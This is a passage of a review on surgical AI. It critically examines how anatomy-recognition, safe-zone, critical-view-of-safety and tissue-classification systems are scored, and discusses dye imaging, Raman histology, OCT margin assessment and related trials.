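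A high Dice score can also be misleading. If a danger zone is 30 mm wide and its outermost 2 mm is the main bile duct, a program that colours all of the zone except the duct still gets a Dice score of 0.97. Some researchers therefore measure the border separately. *Artificial intelligence in the surgical management for colorectal cancer* (Cheang, Han and Jie, 2026) lists a network for rectal cancer surgery, developed on 2,861 images from 157 operations, that colours two layers of tissue as danger zones and the plane between them as safe. Dice was about 0.90 for each danger zone, but only 70% and 73% of the border lay within the permitted distance of the experts' border. For the safe plane, along which the surgeon cuts, Dice was 0.69 and 55% of the border lay within that distance.

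An average score over a whole operation can also hide a failure that lasts a few minutes, because long, easy stretches contribute many frames. *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (Reinke, Li and colleagues, 2025) collects common testing errors from 92 experts. In one of its examples, a program that outlines instruments has a good average Dice score over all frames but does substantially worse in the two most important and complex phases.

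### Hernia and bowel surgery

Eureka is a Japanese system whose connective-tissue version was the first of its class to gain approval in Japan. *Anatomical recognition of dissection layers, nerves, vas deferens, and microvessels* (Mita, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports Eureka's scores for these four structures in keyhole repair of groin hernias. In this operation the surgeon peels the lining of the abdomen off the wall behind it. The surgeon has to follow the loose connective tissue between the two and spare the nerves, the small vessels and the vas deferens, which carries sperm. The training set was 3,000 still images from 150 hernia, stomach and bowel operations, and the test used ten hernia videos.

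| Structure | Mean IoU | Mean Dice |
|---|---|---|
| Loose connective tissue | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Nerves | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| Vas deferens | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Small vessels | 0.30 | 0.45 |

For nerves, the program and the reference overlapped on about a quarter (0.24) of the area that either had marked. Mita and colleagues still call the display highly accurate, based on their own comparison of the videos with and without colour. They argue that earlier studies scored higher because they only had to place rectangles. That is a fair point, and thin nerves are bound to score low. But Mita and colleagues do not count how many nerves the program missed altogether, so a reader cannot tell whether the low score reflects slightly displaced lines or long gaps. They also do not show whether Eureka works in patients with scarring from earlier surgery or radiotherapy.

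Bowel surgery has a larger literature. Surgeons there need to see the ureter, which runs close behind the bowel, and the pelvic nerves that control the bladder and sexual function. These are some of the results that Cheang and colleagues collected from studies published between 2020 and mid-2026:

| Structure | Material | Test | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main artery of the lower bowel | 60 videos, several hospitals | Cross-validation | 0.80 |
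| Ureter | 252 videos, one hospital | Held-out videos | 0.72 |
| Ureter | 86 videos, one hospital | Cross-validation | 0.90 |
| Hypogastric nerve | 194 nerve videos, one hospital | Held-out videos | 0.58 |
| Hypogastric nerve | 245 videos, one hospital | Cross-validation | 0.56 |
| Obturator nerve | 22 videos, one hospital | Cross-validation | 0.79 |
| Nerve-like structures in the pelvis | 70 videos, several hospitals | Held-out material | 0.44 |

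In cross-validation, researchers divide their data into parts, train the program on all but one, test it on the part left out, and repeat until they have tested it on every part. Neither this method nor holding back some of their own videos for testing shows how well the program works at a hospital that supplied no training data.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that large landmarks can score above 0.90, while nerves and the ureter generally score between 0.44 and 0.72. Width explains only part of this difference, since their table also includes a ureter at 0.90 and a nerve at 0.79. The obturator nerve is fairly thick, and the surgeon strips it clean while removing the surrounding lymph nodes, whereas a hypogastric nerve is often a flat band in a web of fibres. Cheang and colleagues also note that the models work under favourable conditions, on structures the surgeon has already exposed.

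The lowest-scoring nerve model in the table, with a Dice score of 0.44, was also one of the best received. Expert surgeons rated its usefulness at 3.38 out of 4. In another study, software identified the ureter or nerves sooner than the surgeon in 75% of cases. These findings suggest that an imprecise outline can help a surgeon know where to look. They are weak evidence about safety, because a surgeon who likes an overlay may not notice a nerve it left out.

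Some of the newest scores are very high. *Deep learning-assisted near-real-time identification of the inferior mesenteric artery and vein* (2026) reports Dice scores of 0.94 for the main artery of the lower bowel and 0.98 for the vein. The test used 460 frames from three patients, all treated at the hospital that supplied the training videos. If the predicted outline were simply shifted sideways, a score of 0.98 on a vein 5 mm wide would correspond to an error of 0.1 mm. Two surgeons tracing the vein separately would probably differ by more than that, so the score may partly reflect that the network learned how this team draws outlines. The study's more useful result may be that separate networks for the artery and the vein gave more balanced results than a single network that distinguished between them.

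Other work from 2026 covers more anatomy but is still weak on thin structures. *Utilising artificial intelligence to identify surgical anatomy during laparoscopic donor nephrectomy* describes a program for kidney donation that was trained on 16 operations and tested on four others, where it did best on the spleen. It did notably worse on the ureter, and the paper suggests this is because the ureter moves, is narrow and may have appeared too rarely in the training images. *Real-time multicenter semantic segmentation for laparoscopic gastrectomy* reports a system for stomach surgery that recognises 18 kinds of instrument and anatomy and has run in the operating room. On material from outside the development set, it reached a mean average precision of 0.832, with stronger results for instruments than for organs. The paper compares this with another group's mean IoU of 0.573 for vessels, but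 the comparison means little because the 0.832 figure counts every detection with an IoU of at least 0.50 as correct, regardless of how far it exceeds that threshold.

### Why the experts' outlines are uncertain

All these scores measure agreement with an expert's outline, the reference label, which is assumed to be correct. Nakanuma, Endo and colleagues (2022), in *An intraoperative artificial intelligence system identifying anatomical landmarks for laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, checked how far experts agree. Their program marked landmarks during ten gallbladder operations at a Japanese university hospital, and surgeons from other hospitals marked the same images. For the bile duct landmark, the Dice score between the program and the outside surgeons was about the same as the average score among those surgeons. Once a program reaches that level, a higher score against one surgeon's outlines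 may only mean it imitates that surgeon more closely. Few papers report how well their annotators agreed, so it is often unclear how much a program could still improve.

Annotators disagree partly because many soft tissues, unlike the liver, have no sharp border. Loose connective tissue thins out gradually into fat, so annotators have to judge where it ends. They have to make the same judgment for nerve networks.

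Sometimes even the identity of the tissue is uncertain. *An artificial intelligence-based nerve recognition model is useful as surgical support technology*, the 2024 paper on the nerve model that surgeons rated so highly, reports that nobody could definitively classify the highlighted pelvic fibres as nerve. Identifying a larger tube depends on knowing where it leads, so a centimetre of ureter visible between two folds of fat can look like an artery. During an operation, the surgeon can trace the tube further or touch it and watch whether it contracts. An annotator working from one still image has to rely on memory of the rest of the video, and a network given only that image has no information from the rest of the video at all. For bile ducts, annotators can use an injected dye that makes the ducts glow. The Korean group that later predicted the duct's fork first annotated 30 liver operations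 this way, and its network reached a Dice score of 0.73 for the ducts.

A duct buried under fat is a different problem because no pixel belongs to it. Annotators can leave it out, which teaches the network that such fat is background, or they can guess where it runs. Many developers avoid the choice by dropping the frame. For the program in *Educational Impact of Artificial Intelligence‐Navigation Surgery on Anatomical Landmark Recognition* (2025), the developers excluded patients with an inflamed gallbladder and then kept only images that clearly showed the landmarks. Corallino, Balla and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review on the use of artificial intelligence to identify anatomical structures*, list similar exclusions in several of the 25 gallbladder studies they reviewed, including the one by Nakanuma's group. If developers select the test images the same way, the score applies only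 to images on which the experts had little doubt.

### Detecting, naming and inferring

Recognition covers three tasks of very different difficulty. To detect a structure, the program only has to find something that stands out from its surroundings, such as a pale cord. To name it, the program must determine whether the cord is a ureter or an artery. To infer a hidden structure, it must predict what lies under tissue the camera cannot see through.

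Telling these structures apart has proved hard enough that researchers have built systems specifically for it. *Distinguishing the Uterine Artery, the Ureter, and Nerves in Laparoscopic Surgical Images* (2024) describes a system with several networks, each of which decides at every pixel whether its own structure is present. The same group had earlier made a semi-automatic tool for hysterectomy, in which surgeons must cut the uterine artery and spare the ureter that passes beside it. A person selected the doubtful region, and the program divided it into small squares, classified each one and labelled the region by majority vote.

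In gallbladder surgery the early results were poor. Corallino and colleagues list a 2020 program with an average precision of 0.32 for the main bile duct and 0.07 for the cystic duct. A later program had a Dice score of only 0.20 for the cystic duct, but its markings at least partly matched the experts' in 77% of cases, so it often found the duct but drew its shape wrongly. For a surgeon about to place a clip, misnaming a duct is far worse than misdrawing its shape, but the Dice score does not single out naming errors. A program that swaps the names of the two ducts scores zero for both, just as it would if it coloured neither, although the swap could lead the surgeon to cut the main duct. Telling these errors apart requires a confusion matrix, a table of which structures the program took for which, and the kidney donation study includes one.

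The gallbladder program in the 2026 pilot study also infers the position of hidden anatomy. It colours a region around the main bile duct that extends up to a line through three landmarks, one of which is the point where the gallbladder meets the cystic duct. That point is often hidden before dissection, so the annotators drew the line through an "imaginary" junction, which they worked out partly from pictures taken after the surgeon had uncovered it. These later pictures gave the network a target that nobody could have drawn from the early frame alone. However, the network learns where the junction usually lies under tissue of that appearance, so in a patient whose duct runs elsewhere, the colour may mark the usual position instead of the actual one.

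The three tasks can look identical on the screen. The surgeon can inspect the evidence for a green patch over a visible ureter, but a patch over fat that hides the ureter is based on what the network learned from other patients. Cheang and colleagues think that what surgeons really need is guidance to hidden structures, and they propose basing it on the patient's own scans. That would require aligning the scans with tissue that has moved since they were taken.

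### Safe and unsafe zones

A program can also mark where it is safe to dissect, without naming the ducts. The best-known example is GoNoGoNet, which Madani and colleagues built for gallbladder surgery and published in 2022. It colours a "Go" zone close to the lower edge of the gallbladder and a "No-Go" zone deeper in, where the main bile duct and the vessels to the liver lie. *Artificial intelligence applied to laparoscopic cholecystectomy* reports that the team labelled ten frames from each of 290 videos from American and European hospitals, using only frames from before the surgeon clipped anything. (Corallino and colleagues give 308 videos.) Three surgeons marked the zones and a fourth, a specialist in liver and bile duct surgery, reviewed their work.

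Corallino and colleagues report Dice scores of 0.70 for the Go zone and 0.83 for the No-Go zone. The pixel accuracies, 94% and 95%, overstate the program's performance because most of a frame belongs to neither zone, and pixels correctly left blank count as accurate. The sensitivities are more informative. The program coloured 69% of the pixels that the surgeons considered safe and 80% of those they considered dangerous, so a fifth of the dangerous area carried no warning.

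Laplante and colleagues then compared GoNoGoNet with six expert surgeons on 25 more videos. It marked only 52% of the area the experts called safe, but they agreed with 94% of what it marked as safe. Missing a safe area is better than marking an unsafe one as safe, because a missing Go label only leaves the surgeon to rely on their own judgment. Sensitivity for the No-Go zone was again 80%. The comparison excluded operations with a poor view of the area where the ducts meet.

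These results are several years old, but newer network designs had not surpassed them by 2024. That year, Protserov and colleagues trained two networks on 314 videos and obtained Dice scores of 0.57 and 0.60 for the Go zone and 0.76 for the No-Go zone. They used a different test, so the lower scores do not prove that their networks were worse. The zones seem to correspond to real danger. In another study that Corallino and colleagues include, surgeons did significantly more of their dissection outside the Go zone in operations that led to a bile duct injury than in control operations.

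### Checking the critical view of safety

The Critical View of Safety is a rule for confirming the anatomy before cutting, and software can check whether the surgeon has met its three criteria. The surgeon must have cleared fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle between the gallbladder, the liver and the main duct, freed the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver, and exposed two and only two structures entering the gallbladder. DeepCVS, which Mascagni and colleagues published in 2022, uses one network to segment the anatomy and a second to judge the criteria from the segmented picture.

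Corallino and colleagues report a mean IoU of 0.7 for DeepCVS on material from 201 videos, none with abnormal duct anatomy. Its sensitivity for the critical view was 70% and its specificity 72%, so it wrongly passed 28% of the images that did not show the critical view according to the reference. In a later chapter, Mascagni and colleagues describe this performance as approaching that of expert raters. That comparison offers limited reassurance, because the human annotators agreed on whether the surgeon had cleared the triangle in only 68% of cases.

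The data have since improved greatly. The SAGES challenge, organised by the American society of endoscopic surgeons, collected 1,000 videos from 54 institutions in 24 countries. Each video stops at the first clip and was rated by three experts from a pool of twenty. *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) uses these videos to study what happens when a program must either confirm the critical view or ask the surgeon to check again. In 495 of the 700 training videos, at least two of the three experts did not consider the view sufficient. In 135 of those 495, which Xiang and colleagues call disputed, the third expert had accepted it.

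Developers would normally set the program's threshold so that it wrongly confirms no more than, say, 10% of insufficient videos on average. Xiang and colleagues did this and then ran the program once on 300 test videos. It confirmed 8 of the 39 disputed videos, or 21%, so its errors were concentrated in cases that had already misled one expert.

Xiang and colleagues prove that this follows from the way the labels arise. They assume that for each video some share of all experts would accept the view, and that three experts picked at random supply the label. An ideal program would rank the videos by that share. Disputed videos tend to have a higher share than those that all three experts rejected, so they rank higher. If the program is allowed to wrongly confirm a fixed number of insufficient videos, these will come from the top of the ranking, where the disputed ones tend to be. As the program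 gets better at predicting expert opinion, more of these errors fall on disputed videos. The eleven models they compared fitted this pattern, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between accuracy and false confirmation of disputed videos, though the confidence interval ran from just below zero to 0.92.

Xiang and colleagues address this with a stricter threshold that also limits errors among the disputed videos. With it, the program confirmed 2 of the disputed test videos instead of 8. But it confirmed only 10% of the sufficient videos in time, down from 35%, and about half of all the videos it confirmed were still ones the panel had judged insufficient. They do not claim that such a check is ready for clinical use.

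The lone expert could have been right and the majority wrong, in which case some of these "errors" are not errors, but there is no way to tell from the video alone. Because the check is meant to stop a surgeon from clipping too early, it seems safer to treat disagreement among the experts as a reason to look again.

### Surgical foundation models

Most of the programs described so far learned one operation from a few dozen or a few hundred labelled videos. A foundation model is trained first on unlabelled video, as some earlier programs were, but on a far larger and more varied collection, so that developers can adapt one model to many tasks. *A generalizable foundation model for intraoperative understanding across surgical procedures* (Park, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) describes ZEN, a model trained on 4.3 million frames from more than 4,780 videos of over 21 kinds of operation.

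ZEN learned by distillation, meaning it was trained to reproduce the internal outputs of two existing networks. One had learned from surgical images alone and was good at locating things, while the other had learned from surgical video paired with text and was good at linking pictures to words. Park and colleagues tested ZEN on 20 tasks. In segmentation, its Dice scores were 6.3% higher than the next best model's on gallbladder operations, 5.3% higher on abdominal organs in rectal surgery and 3.6% higher on instruments in prostate surgery. ZEN also came first when the researchers adapted each model with only one to five labelled videos. This may matter more than the gain in accuracy, because surgeons have little time to draw outlines, and rarer operations may never have hundreds of labelled recordings.

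The gain on the critical view of safety was negligible. ZEN's mean average precision was 0.386, against 0.382 for one of the two networks it had learned from, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average precision is the proportion of the frames selected by a program that are correct, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. A program that guesses at random scores roughly the proportion of positive frames in the data, so ZEN's 0.386 is not comparable with figures from other datasets, though it is still far from the maximum of 1.

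The labels for that test came from the dataset described in *Cholec80-CVS*. Two surgeons, who had removed about 700 and 470 gallbladders, each worked with a trainee to label 40 of the 80 videos. All four discussed a video only if the pair that labelled it thought their annotation was unreliable, so nobody outside the pair checked the other labels used to score ZEN.

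## Telling tumour and poorly supplied tissue from healthy tissue

Besides identifying structures such as the ureter, surgeons need to know the condition of tissue, for example whether part of a polyp has become cancerous or whether a cut end of bowel receives enough blood to heal. Both problems can be invisible in the white light of an endoscope, so most methods use an instrument to measure something the eye cannot see and AI to interpret the measurement.

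The answers are also harder to check. An expert can outline a ureter on a video frame, and colleagues can review the outline the same day. For tumour, the reference label is usually a pathologist's report on the removed tissue. The report can take days, and it describes thin slices that must be matched to their original location in the patient. Whether bowel had enough blood can't be determined definitively from a slide, so developers can either train a program on experts' opinions of the image or wait to see whether the patient has a complication, which may have other causes.

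### The inflow of a dye

Surgeons already use indocyanine green, a glowing dye, to judge blood supply. They mostly go by how bright the tissue looks, but a program can measure how the brightness changes over time. *Geotemporal Fluorophore Biodistribution Mapping of Colorectal Cancer* applies this method to rectal tumours. The camera records 30 frames a second, and software corrects the video for movement of the camera and the tissue. The software then measures the brightness of every pixel seven times a second. Each pixel's brightness curve rises as the dye arrives and falls as it drains away, and the software reduces the curve to a few numbers, such as the slope of the fall.

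Cancers grow disordered blood vessels, so the curves for a tumour should differ from those for healthy tissue. *Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Surgery* points out that small vessels vary so much from person to person that the same measurement can mean different things in different patients, so the program has to compare tissue within one patient. The method covers the camera's whole field of view.

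*Real-time administration of indocyanine green in combination with computer vision* is an early study of cancer that had spread to the liver. Within 90 seconds of the dye injection, the program correctly classified 97.2% of 132 tumour regions and all six benign regions. But the regions came from only 25 patients, and only one patient had a benign lesion, a cyst, so the study provides very little evidence about false alarms.

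CLASSICA, a European project, is testing the idea on rectal polyps larger than 2 cm. Surgeons can remove many of these through the anus, but how deep they should cut depends on whether the polyp contains cancer. A biopsy takes only a few fragments and can miss the cancerous part. CORDIS's *Validating AI in Classifying Cancer in Real-Time Surgery*, a progress report on the EU's research portal, says biopsy is unreliable for 46% to 59% of such polyps. The CLASSICA software estimates how likely the polyp is to contain cancer and marks the area with the most abnormal flow so that the surgeon can biopsy it.

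Boland, Mac Aonghusa and colleagues reported the first figures in *Predicting cancer in rectal neoplasia using artificial intelligence and fluorescence angiography*. They enrolled 100 patients, reported 80% accuracy for each of two versions of the method, and concluded that it outperformed biopsy and MRI. A larger analysis by Arezzo (2026), *Artificial intelligence classification of rectal neoplasia by endoscopic fluorescence perfusion analysis*, reversed that ranking. It covered 190 videos of 182 patients at six centres. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers that a method detected, and specificity is the share of benign polyps that it classified as benign.

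| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy | 70.8% | 100% | 81.7% |
| MRI | 85.4% | 44.1% | 72.7% |
| Expert surgeon's opinion during the operation | 79.1% | 80.0% | 79.5% |
| AI, dye curves only | 77.6% | 39.8% | 61.1% |
| AI, dye curves with a measure of their variability | 73.5% | 48.2% | 62.6% |
| AI, dye curves with MRI and clinicians' predictions | 86.0% | 71.1% | 79.5% |

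Since 57.9% of the patients had cancer, a program that labelled every polyp cancerous would have been right about 58% of the time. The AI using dye curves alone was right 61% of the time and wrongly classified six in ten benign polyps as cancerous. Adding the MRI results and the clinicians' predictions from before the operation raised its accuracy to the surgeon's. This combination detected more cancers than the surgeon but also misclassified more benign polyps. It is unclear how much the dye contributed to that result, because the clinicians' predictions may account for much of it.

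The earlier figure of 80% was always uncertain because it came from fewer than 90 usable cases. The two groups of patients probably differed too, since biopsy had detected only 23% of the cancers in the first group and 71% in the second. Boland and colleagues had also left out patients with an earlier excision and those whose polyps lay too low to see with the access port in place. Such cases are difficult because the curve records blood flow, which can change for reasons other than cancer. In a 2024 study, *Surgeon assessment of significant rectal polyps using white light endoscopy*, the AI misjudged two of the seven benign polyps. The access port was pressing on one of them, and the other had grown back after an earlier excision, which had probably disturbed the local blood flow.

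The next stage is a live trial of the software. *Protocol for CLASSICA software as medical device trial* (Niemiec and Arezzo, 2025) describes a plan to enrol up to 127 patients at seven centres in five countries and to compare AI-guided biopsy with ordinary biopsy and with the pathology of the removed polyp. According to CORDIS, the first patients had joined in Dublin by April 2025, but a study of AI-assisted removal was still in preparation.

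Other programs use the same dye to judge blood supply. After removing a piece of bowel, the surgeon joins the two open ends, and the join leaks if it does not heal properly. ISRCTN's summary for the public, *The IntAct Trial*, explains that a good blood supply can reduce this risk. Mc Entee, Delaney and colleagues, in *Iterative evolution and deployment of AUGUR-AI*, trained a program on expert surgeons' decisions about where to staple the bowel. They ran it during operations on 13 patients and report accuracy above 95%. Another network, cited in *Left colic artery–preserving radical rectal cancer surgery*, sorted blood supply into adequate and poor with more than 99% accuracy. AUGUR-AI's score, like an overlap score, measures agreement with experts. It would take far more than 13 patients to tell whether bowel that the program approves leaks less often.

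### Microscope images without a slide

When surgeons need a pathologist's opinion during an operation, they usually ask for a frozen section. A technician freezes a piece of tissue, slices it thinly and stains it, and the pathologist looks at it under a microscope. Stimulated Raman histology produces images of fresh tissue without freezing, slicing or staining it. Two laser beams make chemical bonds in the tissue vibrate, and the microscope measures the response at two frequencies, one typical of fat and the other of protein and genetic material. Software combines the two measurements into a picture that looks much like a stained slide.

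In 2020 Hollon and colleagues trained a neural network to read such pictures of brain tumours. Ahmed, Othman and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning approaches for patient safety in complex surgery*, report that it classified specimens within 2.5 minutes with 94.6% accuracy, which matched frozen section. Later programs, reviewed in *Intelligent histology for tumor neurosurgery*, also predict a tumour's molecular type and look for tumour cells that have spread into the surrounding brain. The technique has also reached prostate surgery, where a network's results matched conventional pathology in 96.5% of 113 biopsies, according to *Intraoperative Techniques Aiding Margin Assessment and Nerve Sparing During Robot-Assisted Radical Prostatectomy*.

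Tumour is harder to identify in patients whose brain tumour may have come back. Radiotherapy can kill healthy brain tissue, and this damage, called radiation necrosis, can look like new tumour on a scan. Fürtjes, Al Shughri and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of intraoperative artificial intelligence-assisted label-free stimulated Raman histology*, tested two networks on such patients in Cologne and Freiburg. One was a commercial program that separates tumour from non-tumour, and the other was Hollon's network, which chooses among 14 tissue types. The surgeon took a sample of 1 to 3 cubic millimetres, the microscope imaged about 3 square millimetres of it within three minutes, and each network needed roughly another minute.

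The commercial program recognised 185 of 187 tumour images but also labelled 22 of 75 non-tumour images as tumour, including 5 of the 14 that showed radiation necrosis. The reference was the joint opinion of two neuropathologists who looked at the same Raman images, so these results measure how well the program interprets the images, but not whether tumour is missing from the images. Raising the program's threshold from 40 to 59 cut the false alarms from 22 to 6 but increased the missed tumour images from 2 to 9. Fürtjes and colleagues chose the new threshold using these same images, so it may work less well on other patients.

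Hollon's network identified the correct tissue type in only 46.9% of the images. It was correct in 62% of images from patients previously treated with surgery alone, and in 39% of those from patients who had also had radiotherapy and drugs. Only about 5% of the cases in its training data were recurrent tumours, and radiation necrosis was not among the 14 types it could identify. The 94.6% figure therefore did not show how well the network would perform on treated tissue, although the network still separated tumour from non-tumour fairly well.

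All these figures also exclude the 120 of 382 images that the neuropathologists judged too poor to interpret. Of those, 110 had passed the commercial program's own minimum quality check, so in ordinary use the program would have given an answer for each of them.

Each image also covers only 3 square millimetres, so covering a wound surface of 10 square centimetres would take about 330 samples and more than 16 hours of imaging. Surgeons can use Raman histology to check particular spots, but they have to choose those spots themselves.

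### Whole surfaces and removed lumps

Hyperspectral imaging can cover the whole surgical field at once. For each pixel, a hyperspectral camera records the brightness of many narrow wavelength bands, compared with an ordinary colour camera's three values. Tissues absorb and scatter these bands differently, so each tissue has a characteristic pattern, which *From Image-Guided Surgery to Computer-Assisted Real-Time Diagnosis with Hyperspectral and Multispectral Imaging* calls a "spectral fingerprint". A network then classifies each pixel by its pattern, without the surgeon having to touch the tissue or take a sample.

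The accuracy is still modest. *Machine Learning-Based Fluorescence Assessment for Augmented Imaging and Decision Support* describes a group that attached a hyperspectral camera to a surgical microscope, collected 52 images from brain tumour operations and sorted the pixels into seven categories with 80% accuracy. Another group separated tumour, normal tissue, blood vessels and background with an average F1 score of about 70%. Much of the work on head and neck cancer has used tissue outside the body. *Medical hyperspectral imaging* notes that glare on such samples could worsen classification, and glare is also common during surgery, where a bright lamp shines on wet tissue.

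Optical coherence tomography uses reflected light to build a cross-section of the top layer of tissue, much as ultrasound uses reflected sound. Its most advanced surgical use with AI is in breast cancer, where the surgeon needs to know whether cancer reaches the surface, or margin, of the removed lump. If it does, some cancer has probably stayed in the patient. In the United States, about 20% of these operations lead to another one, according to Perimeter Medical Imaging AI (2026), the maker of a system called Claire.

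The surgical team scans the removed lump with Claire to a depth of 2 mm. The software marks suspicious spots, and the surgeon examines the same images. If they look worrying, the surgeon can shave more tissue from the matching side of the cavity. FDA approved Claire on 3 March 2026, according to its *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2026). The approved use, quoted in Perimeter Medical Imaging AI's *Perimeter Showcases Claire™ for Intraoperative Breast Cancer Margin Assessment at ASBrS 2026* (2026), does not allow Claire to replace ordinary pathology and excludes several groups of patients, such as those whose main diagnosis is lobular cancer. Perimeter Medical Imaging AI's *Intermountain Health Brings Perimeter's Claire™ to the Operating Room* (2026) reports that the first US health system to use Claire commercially began in August.

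The main trial involved 206 patients, according to MedPath's *Perimeter Medical Submits FDA Premarket Approval for AI-Enabled OCT System*. Perimeter reports 88.1% accuracy for margins and significantly fewer patients with cancer left behind than with standard care alone. It describes fewer repeat operations only as a potential benefit. CancerNetwork (2026) reports that in six patients the extra shaves contained cancer, although standard care and the pathologist had both missed it at the previous margin. Pathology is the reference label, so if it can miss cancer, some of the "false alarms" in studies like this one may have been correct.

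Results for similar systems are uneven. *Intraoperative Margin Control in Eyelid Tumor Surgery* cites a study of 113 pieces of removed tissue in which expert readers had a sensitivity of 93.7% but a specificity of only 58.3%. AI-assisted analysis raised the specificity to 81.2%. *Artificial intelligence in the radiologic assessment of ductal carcinoma in situ* describes a breast tissue network with 94% overall accuracy. The network did worst on ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer still confined to the milk ducts, with an F1 score of 0.65, and the study had only three samples of this cancer.

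### How often a flag is right

A surgeon looking at a flagged spot wants to know how likely it is to be tumour. This probability, the positive predictive value (PPV), depends on how common tumour is among the places tested as well as on the sensitivity and specificity:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose a program has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, better than most of the results above, and checks 10,000 points on the wall of a wound after the surgeon has removed the visible tumour. If 1% of the points still contain tumour, there are 100 tumour points and 9,900 healthy ones. The program flags 95 of the tumour points and 495 of the healthy ones, so about 16% of its 590 flags are correct.

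The same program's flags are right much more often where tumour is common. If half the points contain tumour, 95% of its flags are right. Predictive values from studies of suspicious samples therefore do not apply to a search for the last remnants of tumour. In the study by Fürtjes and colleagues, 89.4% of the commercial program's positive results were right, but 71% of the images showed tumour. If only 1% had shown tumour, about 3% of the positive results would be right at the same sensitivity and specificity.

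A flag that is right 16% of the time can still be worth acting on, depending on what the surgeon would have to remove. In the example, cutting out every flagged point removes about five healthy points for each one with tumour. That makes sense only if leaving a tumour point behind is more than about five times as harmful as removing a healthy one. This may well be true when the healthy tissue is a little extra fat from the breast, but often isn't when it lies beside the nerves needed for erection or in a part of the brain needed for speech.

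The surgeon can also check a flag before cutting. A second test with the same sensitivity and specificity, applied to the 590 flagged points, would confirm about 90 of the tumour points and 25 of the healthy ones, so 78% of the confirmed flags would be correct. A wide-field method could find suspicious places for a slower microscope to examine, much as CLASSICA uses dye flow to choose where to take a biopsy. The calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated. If scarring or inflammation causes errors in both, the second test adds much less.

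It is also easy to read too much into the absence of a flag. In the example, 99.95% of the unflagged points are healthy, but so are 99% of all the points. The program missed five tumour points, and whether that matters depends on what later treatment can do about them.

### Three trials without AI

Developers generally assume that surgeons who know more about the tissue will operate better and that patients will benefit. Three large randomised trials have tested this assumption, using information from a dye or a pathologist rather than from AI.

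The IntAct trial tested whether dye imaging prevents leaks after rectal cancer surgery. Earlier pooled analyses had favoured the dye, but some randomised trials had found no significant advantage. *Intraoperative fluorescence angiography with indocyanine green to prevent anastomotic leak* (Jayne, Croft and Corrigan, 2025) reports the trial, which randomised 766 patients at 28 centres in eight European countries. In the dye group, the surgeon marked where to cut the bowel in ordinary light, then checked the blood supply with the dye, and again after making the join. In the other group, the surgeon used ordinary light only.

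Within 90 days, leaks that needed treatment occurred in 36 of 343 patients in the dye group (10%) and 54 of 355 in the other (15%), with p = 0.087. If the difference is real, the dye prevents about one leak in every 21 operations. But the confidence interval for the odds of a leak ran from 58% lower to 6% higher with the dye, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Only the less severe leaks were less common in the dye group. Grade B leaks, which need treatment but no further operation, occurred in 3% of the dye group and 9% of the other, while grade C leaks, which need another operation, occurred in 7% and 6%. BJS Academy's *Intraoperative fluorescence angiography with indocyanine green to prevent anastomotic leak* (2026) concludes that the dye may reduce minor leaks but not major ones. The trial was also unblinded, and a leak counts as grade B partly because a doctor decides to treat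 it, so knowing who had received the dye could have influenced the count.

AVOID covered keyhole and robotic bowel surgery more broadly, with 931 procedures. Clinically relevant leaks occurred in 9% of one group and 7% of the other (p = 0.4), a difference that chance could easily produce. BJS Academy's *Indocyanine green near-infrared fluorescence bowel perfusion assessment to prevent anastomotic leakage* (2025) does not recommend the dye for general use, but notes that the investigators think it might help with cancers where the colon meets the rectum.

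NeuroSAFE PROOF had a clearer result. The nerves that control erection run along both sides of the prostate. A surgeon removing a cancerous prostate can try to leave them in place, but cutting so close to the gland risks leaving cancer behind. In the NeuroSAFE technique, a pathologist examines frozen sections of the prostate's surface next to the nerves during the operation. If that surface is clear of cancer, the surgeon can keep the nerves. *Effect of NeuroSAFE-guided RARP versus standard RARP on erectile function* (Dinneen, Almeida-Magana and colleagues, 2025) compared this technique with standard robotic surgery, in which a plan made before the operation determined how much nerve to spare.

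Of the 381 men who had surgery at five British hospitals, 344 provided an erectile function score after a year. The average was 12.7 out of 25 with NeuroSAFE and 9.7 without, and the adjusted difference of 3.18 was highly significant. All the men had scored at least 22 before surgery, so both groups lost a great deal of function. Urinary continence was better with NeuroSAFE at three months but not at six. The men learned after the operation which nerves the surgeon had spared, and this could have affected their questionnaire answers. A year is also too short to know whether sparing more nerve lets more cancers return.

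The results most likely differ because a frozen section leads more directly than the dye to a decision that changes the outcome. A clear frozen section lets the surgeon keep a nerve that the plan might have sacrificed, and erections depend on that nerve. Dinneen and colleagues found a greater benefit in men who would not otherwise have had the nerves spared on both sides, as expected if the pathologist's answer changed the operation. In bowel surgery, surgeons using ordinary light often choose a well-supplied place to cut anyway, so the dye doesn't change the decision. Even when the surgeon moves the cut, the join can leak for reasons unrelated to blood supply, such as tension on the bowel.

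The dye also gives a less definite answer than a pathologist, who reports whether there are cancer cells at a margin. A surgeon looking at glowing bowel has to judge whether it is bright enough to indicate a good blood supply. Jayne and colleagues call for a standard way to read the dye, which AI could help provide. If the dye trials fell short because surgeons read the glow inconsistently, a program such as AUGUR-AI might produce a benefit that the trials did not show. But if most of the remaining leaks have other causes, more consistent readings will not prevent them. To find out, a trial would have to compare AI readings of the dye with surgeons' readings and count the leaks in each group.

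In prostate surgery, surgeons already use frozen sections to decide whether to keep the nerves beside the prostate, so AI would only have to supply the pathologist's answer faster or at hospitals that cannot offer frozen sections. A pilot study called ROBOSPEC has begun to test this by comparing AI-assisted Raman histology with frozen section on samples taken from beside the nerves of 18 patients. A missed tumour is the error to watch for, because the surgeon would then keep the nerve and leave the cancer next to it.

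## Aligning scans with tissue that moves

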